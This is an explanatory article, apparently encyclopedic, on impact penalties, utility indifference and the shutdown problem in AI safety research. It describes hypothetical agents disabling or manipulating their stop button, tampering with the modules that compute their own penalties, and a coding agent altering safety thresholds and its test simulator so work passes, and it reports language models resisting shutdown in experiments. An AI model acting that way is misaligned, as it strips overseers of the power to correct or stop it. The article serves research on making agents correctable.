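# Impact penalties and utility indifference in the design of artificial agents

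## Why limit an agent instead of perfecting its goal

Impact penalties and utility indifference are two ways to limit an artificial agent whose objective may be wrong. To apply an impact penalty, designers subtract from the agent's objective a term that grows with how much the agent changes the world. Utility indifference adjusts the agent's utilities so that it expects the same value whether or not a chosen event happens, usually its own shutdown. Both methods leave the rest of the objective unchanged, including any mistakes in it. Most of this work is theoretical, with experiments in small simulated worlds, and it assumes a fairly simple model of an agent.

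### A robot, a box, a vase and a button

In that picture the agent maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the number of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, and then it takes the action with the highest sum. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, utility comes in instalments called rewards, one after each action, and the agent tries to make their expected total as large as it can. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action after each possible history. To compare two actions it needs their Q-values. The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on:

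$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. (The example below sets $\gamma = 1$, so nothing is discounted.)

Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used nearly the same example to introduce side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not require. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for finishing, as in the small test environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The shortest path takes ten steps and knocks over the vase, while the path around the vase takes twelve. At the start, a step towards the vase has a Q-value of 50 − 10 = 40, and a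 step to the side has a Q-value of 50 − 12 = 38.

So the robot breaks the vase to gain 2 points, and it would do the same for a hundredth of a point, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is intact. Amodei and colleagues add that such effects can be expected to be bad on average, because people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it and a disturbance tends to move it away from that.

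The operator has a stop button and, worried about the vase, will press it with probability one half before the robot sets off. A stopped robot collects nothing. If the robot leaves the button alone, it gets ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20 on average. If it first spends four steps unplugging the button's transmitter, it is certain to finish and gets 40 − 4 = 36. Unplugging loses 4 and gains 40 times the chance of a press, so the robot does better by unplugging whenever that chance is above one in ten.

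An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch without having a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, likewise concludes that the errand itself creates a subgoal of disabling the switch. Leike and colleagues built this situation into one of their environments. On its way to the goal, the agent crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of interrupting it and holding it there until the episode ends, losing a point per step. The highest-scoring policy takes a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption.

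Researchers dispute how far the argument generalises. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, hold that almost any utility function gives an agent some incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that even if staying on would help an agent with some goal, concluding that it will resist shutdown requires assumptions about everything else it values. An agent that also gives weight to human preferences might lose more by resisting than it gains. This logic seems right, and the box robot illustrates the missing assumption, since its reward depends only on the box. But the logic is less reassuring as a guide to design, because the designers who worry about shutdown are the ones who cannot be sure what else their agent values.

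We can learn rather little from shutdown tests on current language models about an agent built to maximise an explicit utility function, because nobody built these models that way. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which three models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, and a follow-up in which another team removed the effect by telling models exactly how to shut themselves down. More recently, in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent seven models a stop request in the middle of a task, with a way to check that it was genuine, and found overall non-compliance of 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the setting.

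### Why a longer list of rules does not help much

The obvious fix is to add a penalty for breaking the vase to the robot's reward. With a 10-point penalty, the short path scores 30 and the path around the vase scores 38, so the robot goes around.

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption in advance. Leike and colleagues call the approach labour-intensive and brittle. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, grant that it can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but doubt that it scales to varied ones. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, connect the difficulty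 with the frame problem, an old obstacle in artificial intelligence. A single action can have so many effects that nobody can list them all.

Even with a complete list of effects to avoid, designers would have to weigh each one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example that knocking over a vase is acceptable on the way to saving a life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. Designers also cannot forbid everything irreversible, because some tasks require it. Krakovna and colleagues point to a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The weights may not add up, either. A bucket of water and a rack of electronics are each harmless in most rooms, but not together. Designers may therefore have to weigh combinations of effects, and twenty objects that can each be whole or damaged have over a million combinations.

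The list also has to grow as the agent becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider the goal of filtering spam from an account. A weak system can only do this by sorting messages, while a very powerful one could do it by shutting down the internet. The powerful system's designers would have to keep adding clauses against killing people, imprisoning them, causing loss of happiness or free will, and so on, including clauses for actions that nobody has yet thought of.

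For the stop button the trouble is worse, because there the robot gains by finding the gap. Fine it 20 points for unplugging the transmitter and that option drops from 36 to 16, below the 20 it expects from leaving the button alone. But if it can talk the operator into leaving the room in three steps, it gets 37 and pays no fine. Soares and colleagues considered penalties of this sort and rejected them on the ground that they set the agent searching for some exotic way round the definition. Even if the search fails, they argue, building a machine that runs it was already a mistake. Their comparison is with an engineer who finds that a toaster burns the bread and fits it with a cooling element. (The same worry hangs over a general impact penalty if the formula for impact has holes in it.)

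Designers instead wanted a limit they could define without knowing what else the objective contains. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a guard who can destroy it with a detonator. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. Designers could remove its reason to do so by making destruction worth exactly as much to it as successful defection. But if they could identify defection in the utility function precisely enough to do that, they could just make defection worthless. The method is therefore useful only when the utility function is too complicated to follow. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make this a defining feature of such methods. Designers perform a fairly simple operation on a reward they may not understand, and the resulting indifference should persist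 even if the agent is much more capable than they are. They do, however, need to be able to access and change the utility function.

The case for impact penalties is similar, but it emphasizes the designers' ability to try again. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) treats reward design as a repeated game. The designers will get the reward wrong, see the result and try again, so they need to rule out only the mistakes that cannot be undone. Turner and colleagues accept an agent that wastes time pacing the factory floor, so long as it does not wreck the factory.

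### Three devices

Designers can penalize the agent for changing the world, giving it its task reward minus a weight λ times some measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline. This is meant to prevent side effects such as the broken vase without anyone having to mention vases. Alternatively, they can make the agent indifferent to an event such as being stopped, by adding a term to its utility in the stopped case so that it loses nothing. This should prevent the robot from unplugging the transmitter or provoking the operator into pressing the button. A third option is to make the agent act as if the event could not happen, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief, so that it does not prepare for the event at all. A robot that plans as though nobody will ever press the button compares 40 with 36 and treats preparing as four wasted steps.

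There is at least one serious alternative to limiting an agent, which is to make it uncertain about what its operator wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a robot of this kind that treats a press of its off switch as evidence that its plan was bad. They prove that such a robot never does worse by leaving the decision to a perfectly rational operator. It may do worse with a fallible one, and their example is a self-driving car with a toddler on board, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty does not help designers correct a mistake in how the robot learns what people want. For example, a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction would study which drugs produce the most of it, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, sort the answers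 to shutdown resistance into indifference, ignorance (their word for acting as if the event will not occur) and uncertainty, and treat impact penalties separately, as a remedy for side effects.

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subordinate. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most goal-directed systems, which made the off switch look less dependable. Armstrong's note on indifference followed in 2010, and the shutdown problem took its present form in 2015. Work on impact penalties picked up a little later. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical research problems in 2016, and several formal measures of impact appeared between 2017 and 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes one of those measures and replaces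 the fixed λ with a weight that the system recalibrates as it runs.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes the command. Soares and colleagues set it up in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility, $U_N$, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it. The shutdown utility, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single utility function $U$ that meets five requirements:

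1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is another agent or program that the first one builds or sets running.)
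5. Otherwise the agent maximises $U_N$.

The third requirement is needed because rewarding the robot for being stopped, as a way to meet the second, can give it a reason to get itself stopped. If the reward is 60 points, the robot expects ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50 when it leaves the button alone, but it gets 56 if it can spend four steps making certain that it is stopped. The reward also gives a robot that cannot reach the button a reason to alarm the operator into pressing it, which is especially bad behaviour for a safety measure to encourage. The fourth requirement covers a robot that stops while a helper it has programmed carries on with the errand. The fifth is needed because a robot that never moves satisfies the other four.

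These requirements are open to dispute. Thorstad drops the third from his own version of the problem, because an agent that encourages its operators to stop it when it is about to cause a catastrophe seems to be doing something right. It is also unclear how an agent would meet the first requirement in practice. A robot holding a heavy box over its head presumably should not just cut its motors, and Soares and colleagues admit that their assumption of a ready-made $U_S$ is unrealistic. They chose the button as a small model of a wider property they call corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if its designers can correct, alter or shut it down without its resisting or manipulating them. Even for the small model, they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

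## Penalising differences from a world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define impact in general terms, so that even a very powerful agent with a careless goal would leave the world much as it was. They give the agent the utility function

$$U = u - \lambda R$$

where $u$ scores the task (filtering spam, say), $R$ is the impact penalty and λ is the penalty weight. They want $u$ to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. $R$ should have no upper bound, so that the agent cannot pay for a large impact with a large success. Suppose filtering can earn at most 1 point, λ is 1 and an idle agent scores 0. Then any plan with an $R$ above 1 scores below zero, however well it filters. If the agent instead earned a point per message with no limit, it could make up for any amount of damage by filtering more messages.

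### The world in which the wire fails

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the agent is never switched on. To give that world definite probabilities, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it is blocked. The agent has a low impact if the future we should expect given $X$ is not too different from the one we should expect given $\neg X$.

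The designers want the agent to run, so they can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, as long as it is not zero. The probability of an event $A$ given $\neg X$ is the chance that both happen divided by the chance of $\neg X$. If the wire never failed, that would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A more awkward problem is that people would probably respond to a failure by checking the wire and trying again, so the baseline would contain the same agent, running a day late. An agent that took this into account could do great damage and still seem to change little, because its replacement would have done the same damage. Armstrong and Levinstein want the agent to ignore these later attempts, but they leave the details to other work. They would also keep the agent in a sealed box, to hide whether it is running rather than to contain it. Any difference between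 the two futures would then come from the agent's decisions and not from people learning that it exists.

Most later work compares the agent with the same agent doing nothing, either from the start or from each new step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this baseline differs slightly from a world without the agent, since an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there.

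With any of these baselines, even a very cautious agent moves some atoms, and small physical differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob and decides the result. They do not want to count this as high impact, because many trivial events could have swung such an election. So they look for measures that count only the effects someone could have predicted from knowing $X$.

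### Four candidates for R

**Cells.** The most concrete measure sorts possible worlds into cells. The designers pick a vast number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these facts have the same values in both. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

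$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Here $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$. Two yes-or-no facts give four cells. If each cell has probability 0.25 without the agent, and the agent's plan changes the probabilities to 0.31, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.25, then $R$ is 0.06.

The comparison would be useless without cells, because a complete description of a world includes whether the agent is running, so every world has probability zero either given $X$ or given $\neg X$. For the same reason, the designers must leave out facts that are tied too closely to the agent, such as its own electricity consumption. They can include the consumption of a whole county if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from noise. Nobody has to measure any of these facts, because the agent only estimates how likely each cell is. The definitions can also be rough. For example, designers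 can define the Shanghai prices as the signal on a certain wire, even though the wire carries something else in some worlds.

A billion yes-or-no facts make $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ cells, and Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no agent could gain much power without disturbing some of those facts. They concede that an agent already in control of the world could set every fact to any value, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

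I don't think the formula as printed would do this reliably.

Suppose that the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the agent, and into any of a million different cells with it. The agent has made every previously possible cell impossible, but $R$, the largest change in any cell's probability, is only 0.000001. Adding facts makes $R$ even smaller, because it divides the probability among more cells. Since $R$ is a difference between two probabilities, it can never exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty without an upper bound. They allow for softer versions of the formula. Adding up the changes over all cells, instead of taking the largest, would give 2 in this example, the highest possible total.

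It is also unclear which facts belong on the list. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) doubt that any natural division of the world into large-scale features would pick out what matters. They repeat Armstrong's argument about an agent whose work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that within a billion years the planets will have moved noticeably from their expected orbits. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. To avoid this result, designers have to choose features that people care about, which means specifying values again, if only roughly.

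**Importance.** Another measure is based on how much it would matter to learn that the agent was running. If the agent has had little effect, this news should be no more informative than any other random fact. The designers assemble a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts that are compatible with both $X$ and $\neg X$, and the penalty is

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, S \subset \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup \neg X)\big|$$

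For an observer who cares about $u'$ and already knows the facts in $S$, the expression between the bars is the difference between the value of $u'$ they expect if the agent is on and the value they expect if it is off. $R$ is the largest absolute difference for any $u'$ and any $S$. Beneficial changes count as much as harmful ones, so a cure for cancer would incur a heavy penalty.

The designers have to exclude utility functions that depend directly on whether the agent is running. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or some other superintelligence, could choose a set that probably contains the utility functions of actual humans, and that the designers could add others as a precaution. Letting a superintelligence choose the set seems to place a lot of trust in the kind of system that the penalty is supposed to restrain. The utility functions also need a common scale, because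 multiplying one by 1,000 multiplies its contribution to $R$ by 1,000 without changing which choices maximise it.

**Detectability.** If somebody lived in London in the nineteenth century and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same thought to the agent. They imagine an ideal reasoner with probabilities $P$, who knows the background $b$ from before the start signal and examines the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. A reasoner who saw everything might always find some trace of the agent, so they supply the data gradually. Let $g^\rho$ be a random sample containing a fraction $\rho$ of all the data. Then

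$$R = \min_\rho \left\{ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid X,b)}{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X,b)}\right) > 10 \ \text{ or } \ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X,b)}{P(g^\rho \mid X,b)}\right) > 10 \right\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}'$ is the agent's own expectation, since the agent can only estimate what the ideal reasoner would conclude. $R$ is the smallest fraction of the data at which the expected ratio between the two probabilities, taken one way round or the other, exceeds ten. (The number ten is arbitrary.)

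This $R$ rises as impact falls, so designers have to invert it before subtracting it as a penalty. An agent that rebuilds the world leaves traces everywhere, so 1% of the data might be enough to detect it, which makes $R$ 0.01. For a discreet agent, the reasoner might need 80%, which makes $R$ 0.8. If λ is 10 and $R$ is used directly, the penalty is 0.1 for the destructive agent and 8 for the discreet one. Using $1 - R$ changes the penalties to 9.9 and 2. Using $1/R$ changes them to 1,000 and 12.5, and lets the penalty grow without limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein wanted. Even then, the agent can lower its penalty by hiding its effects as well as by reducing them.

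**Distance between distributions.** Designers could also skip the choice of facts and compare the two probability distributions over worlds by their general shape, such as their means, variances and peaks. Without a powerful agent the future could go many different ways, while an agent that optimises hard would concentrate the probability on a few worlds. The standard way to compare distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

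$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\neg X} \,\|\, P_X) = \sum_w P_{\neg X}(w) \log \frac{P_{\neg X}(w)}{P_X(w)}$$

The signal failed in every world that is possible given $\neg X$. Such worlds have probability zero given $X$, so the formula divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. Swapping the two distributions does not help. The penalty is infinite whether the agent filters one message or conquers the Earth, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the first plan.

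Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded alternatives from the family of Bregman divergences but leave open whether any of them would work. One is the squared distance, $\sum_w (P_X(w) - P_{\neg X}(w))^2$. No world is possible both with and without the signal, so this reduces to $\sum_w P_X(w)^2 + \sum_w P_{\neg X}(w)^2$. The agent's plans affect only the $P_X$ term, which is large when the future is concentrated on a few worlds. Penalising this concentration fits the original idea, but an agent could keep the term small by making many different terrible futures possible instead of one. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worry that, under any comparison of this kind, the agent might optimise the world for $u$ and still produce a distribution that formally resembles the baseline.

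### Turning down λ

Even with a good $R$, the designers have to choose λ. They could start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing and lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is safe, because the designers might lower λ a million times without any result and then, at the next step, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

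Suppose, for example, that the agent can do nothing ($u = 0$, $R = 0$), follow a careful plan ($u = 0.6$, $R = 3$) or follow a drastic one ($u = 1$, $R = 4$). The careful plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.6/3 = 0.2. But the drastic plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 1/4 = 0.25, and at any such λ it also beats the careful plan. As designers lower λ, the agent therefore switches directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan and never chooses the careful one. If the drastic plan had an $R$ of 5.1, the careful plan would win for λ between about 0.190 and 0.2, and designers who lowered λ from 0.21 to 0.19 in one step would miss that range. If the drastic plan had an $R$ of 100, the careful plan would win for λ between about 0.004 and 0.2.

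So the width of the safe range depends on how much larger the drastic plan's $R$ is. Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason why even a careful plan might have a large $R$. Once people can see that the agent has done anything, they will report and comment on it, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. There may then be no setting at which the agent does something and still has a low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the central failure of tuning, more serious than the size of the steps.

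Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for any environment that is very sensitive to what the agent does. Unless λ is small, the agent does nothing, but a small λ may fail to prevent real harm, because the measure cannot distinguish harmful side effects from harmless chaotic changes. They add that the severity of the problem depends on which actions have these effects. An agent that cannot even move without a heavy penalty is useless, but a heavy penalty for discharging its weapons interferes much less with ordinary work. An agent that predicts better would also have more reason to stay idle, because it would foresee more effects. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach benefits from the agent's ignorance, since an agent that cannot foresee an effect will give it about the same probability with $X$ as with $\neg X$. Designers can't sensibly respond by making the agent worse at predicting,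 because it needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects at all.

Naiff and Goel add that the agent could know about long-term effects that its designers could not foresee, so the designers might not notice when they had left the safe range. The self-adjusting λ of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* rises only after observed harm. This makes it less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where the first observed harm may come too late for a higher λ to help.

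### How much optimisation a flawed objective can bear

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy for what its designers want. One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

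They define catastrophe by comparison with two levels of performance. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best the designers can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or their preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, mostly falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best they can expect from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no such information. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where this is far worse, because the robot now has the competence to rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these levels, and they prove that a proxy can keep the agent above the threshold only if it contains at least

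$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

bits of information about the true preferences. The divergence here is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial level. The number $p$ is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest.

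With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound comes to about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For their coding agent, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version of the theorem relaxes this assumption by allowing perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes, but none between groups.

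Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises less hard. It chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \lambda\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $P_0$ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. (Marklund and colleagues put a multiplier on the reward instead, which is equal to 1/λ.) The divergence can be finite this time because the agent only has to reweight policies that $P_0$ already includes. They prove that, however few bits the designers can convey, there is some proxy and some λ with which the agent does better than $V_0$ by the designers' true standard. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

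The proof uses a proxy made by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise, so the proxy can contain arbitrarily little information about the true reward. When λ is very large, the agent follows $P_0$. As λ decreases, the agent shifts a little probability towards the policies that the proxy favours. These policies are slightly better on average because the noise is unrelated to the true reward. The initial rate of improvement is proportional to the variance in true value among the policies in $P_0$.

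This does not answer Armstrong and Levinstein's objection, though it looks like good news for anyone turning down λ. Armstrong and Levinstein's agent picks a single best plan, so a small change in λ can make it switch to a completely different one. The agent in Goldilocks' Law shifts its probabilities gradually, and its penalty measures how far its behaviour departs from a default, not how far the world departs from a baseline. The theorem also does not specify how high λ has to stay. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but that may not be the one the designers have written.

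### Letting some effects through

The designers want the agent to avoid harmful impact, not all impact. They cannot list every harm, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt that benefit from the penalty.

The easiest thing to exempt is a message, $O$, from the agent. A backup system sends a random message if the agent is off, so that every possible message has some probability either way. The designers then compare worlds in which the same message went out:

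$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|$$

A brilliant message is strong evidence that the agent wrote it, but the formula takes the message as given on both sides of the comparison, so this evidence adds nothing to the penalty. The agent is penalised only for further differences, such as those that would follow if it escaped from its box and began to take over. This leaves the message as the agent's only route to influence, but its contents are unrestricted. The agent could still persuade its reader to do something terrible, or send a design for a machine with a hidden purpose.

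The designers could make the penalty cover the message again by putting a chatbot or a person in the box to write one whenever the agent is off. A coherent message would then no longer show that the agent was on. But the agent would have a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more, so the designers would gain nothing over asking the chatbot directly.

Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by conditioning on success. Suppose the agent recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random device picks one if the agent is off. If the chosen stock later beats all the others, the designers announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement $A$. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning it. The penalty becomes

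$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, A) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, A)\big|$$

and the agent can make its owners rich as long as the resulting world resembles one in which they got rich by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an agent a probability pump, because it makes a result likely that could have happened anyway. The choice of one stock in a thousand also carries just under ten bits of information, which leaves little room for a dangerous message.

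The announcement is only loosely connected with what the designers want, and an agent with the goal of producing it might simply forge it. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that they use the announcement as a sign of success in worlds without the agent, where forgery is not a serious concern, and that the agent has to keep close to those worlds. This works only if success without the agent is reasonably likely. If the designers condition on an announcement that all disease has ended within a week, most of the agentless worlds that contain the announcement will probably be worlds with a hoax, and an agent that resembles them offers no protection. The formula also leaves out worlds in which the announcement never comes. If a plan usually succeeds but wrecks the market when it fails, the agent pays no penalty for the wreck. (They also describe a pair of agents that aim a laser at an asteroid, each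 acting as if the other were off.)

### Yudkowsky's objections

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky likes the aim of low impact because avoiding large effects might be a simpler idea than avoiding bad ones. But he thinks nobody has yet managed to state the simple version.

One difficulty is that every act affects everything a little. Twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually push on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If $R$ counts the things that an agent affects, every action gets the maximum penalty. Subtracting the same amount from every option changes no decision, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. The infinite divergence fails in the same way. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weak agent may have a crude model of the world in which most things are unconnected, so the penalty seems to work. It stops working when the agent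 learns more physics, perhaps when the agent is already too intelligent to shut down.

Measuring the size of effects instead of counting them does not solve the problem in a chaotic system. If any movement by the agent will rearrange the whole atmosphere within a year, the agent may receive no extra penalty for rearranging it to produce a hurricane over a particular city. Armstrong and Levinstein can answer that a deliberate hurricane is predictable and an accidental one is not. Yudkowsky worries that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it, and asks whether the agent could then release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. The example seems a little unfair to the cell measure, since the agent could predict a rise in total deaths without knowing any names, and designers could put that total on the list.

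He also objects to a penalty that can grow without limit. One proposed impact penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero, so an agent with that penalty would have devoted all its effort to reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Inverting the detectability measure as $1/R$ produces the same kind of fraction. With a bounded penalty, however, an agent that has reached the maximum can do further damage without increasing its penalty. Avoiding both problems requires a penalty that keeps growing, but more slowly than the probability of the largest impacts shrinks.

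Even with a sensible formula, the agent may find a strange way to make $R$ small. If it has to cure cancer with the least possible impact, it could kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle. Or it might spread across galaxies to keep everything else in its expected state.

Designers could exempt some consequences of success from the penalty, since they want cured patients to notice that they are well, but they cannot exempt all of them. Yudkowsky's example is an agent told to paint every car pink. People will notice their pink cars, and if the paint contains self-replicating nanomachines, the machines will go on to consume other things. To allow the first consequence and forbid the second, the designers seem to need to judge which is bad, and the low-impact approach was supposed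 to make that judgment unnecessary. He considers a rule that permits whatever typically follows from the task, since most ways of painting a car lead the owner to notice and few involve nanomachines. But an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if some release is typical.

Naiff and Goel would consider learning the impact measure from human feedback. They think people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good, and note that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Also, a learner that errs on the side of caution loses only some usefulness. They admit, though, that the agent might learn to exploit mistakes in the measure. Yudkowsky similarly doubts learned measures, because they may fail when the agent gains options unlike those in its training. He sees a more modest role for a reliable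 measure in ranking a plan's large effects so that people can check them. But ten people who each make 40 quick checks a day would get through only 400, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked thousandth.

### Whether the agent would keep its penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an agent able to modify itself might escape the penalty they propose. An ordinary utility function gives a number to each outcome, but $R$ depends on probability estimates that the agent calculates with one of its own modules. If the agent changed that module to give every cell the same probability with and without the agent, the cell-based $R$ would drop to zero and the agent could pursue $u$ without restraint.

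One could reply that an agent committed to low impact would refuse to make this change, because it currently estimates that the change would lead to a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by this reply, because it depends on how carefully the designers define the module. If the designers define it as whatever a certain box outputs, the agent can alter the box, and if they define it well but overlook the software that prepares its inputs, the agent can alter that software. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent has more reason to tamper with its model of the world than with its reward signal, because escaping the penalty also helps it achieve its goals in the real world.

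More generally, Armstrong and Levinstein hold that any goal that is not a utility function is unstable, meaning that an agent with such a goal will try to change it. Yudkowsky sees no obvious problem of this kind as long as low impact is part of the agent's utility function rather than part of how it searches for plans. But Armstrong and Levinstein say that $R$ is not a utility function, so his reassurance does not cover their construction.

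Several low-impact agents could also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each agent indifferent to the existence and output of the others. They call this a patch, and they are wary of patches because designers who rely on them stop when they can think of no more objections, and the agent may still be unsafe.

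## Choosing what to compare with: baselines and reachability

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalties suit an agent that can estimate probabilities for entire possible worlds. In June 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that a much simpler reinforcement learner could compute while it explores, and they revised it in March 2019. To find out which part of a penalty causes which bad incentive, they split it in two. The baseline is a state $s'_t$ with which to compare the current state $s_t$, and the deviation measure $d$ is a formula for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

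$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

A penalty can be preferable to a hard constraint because the agent can weigh it against its reward. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds gained by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

They also assume that the agent has a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This gives "doing nothing" a definite meaning, at least in a simulation.

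### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails in other cases, using a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a hungry customer eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, and the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

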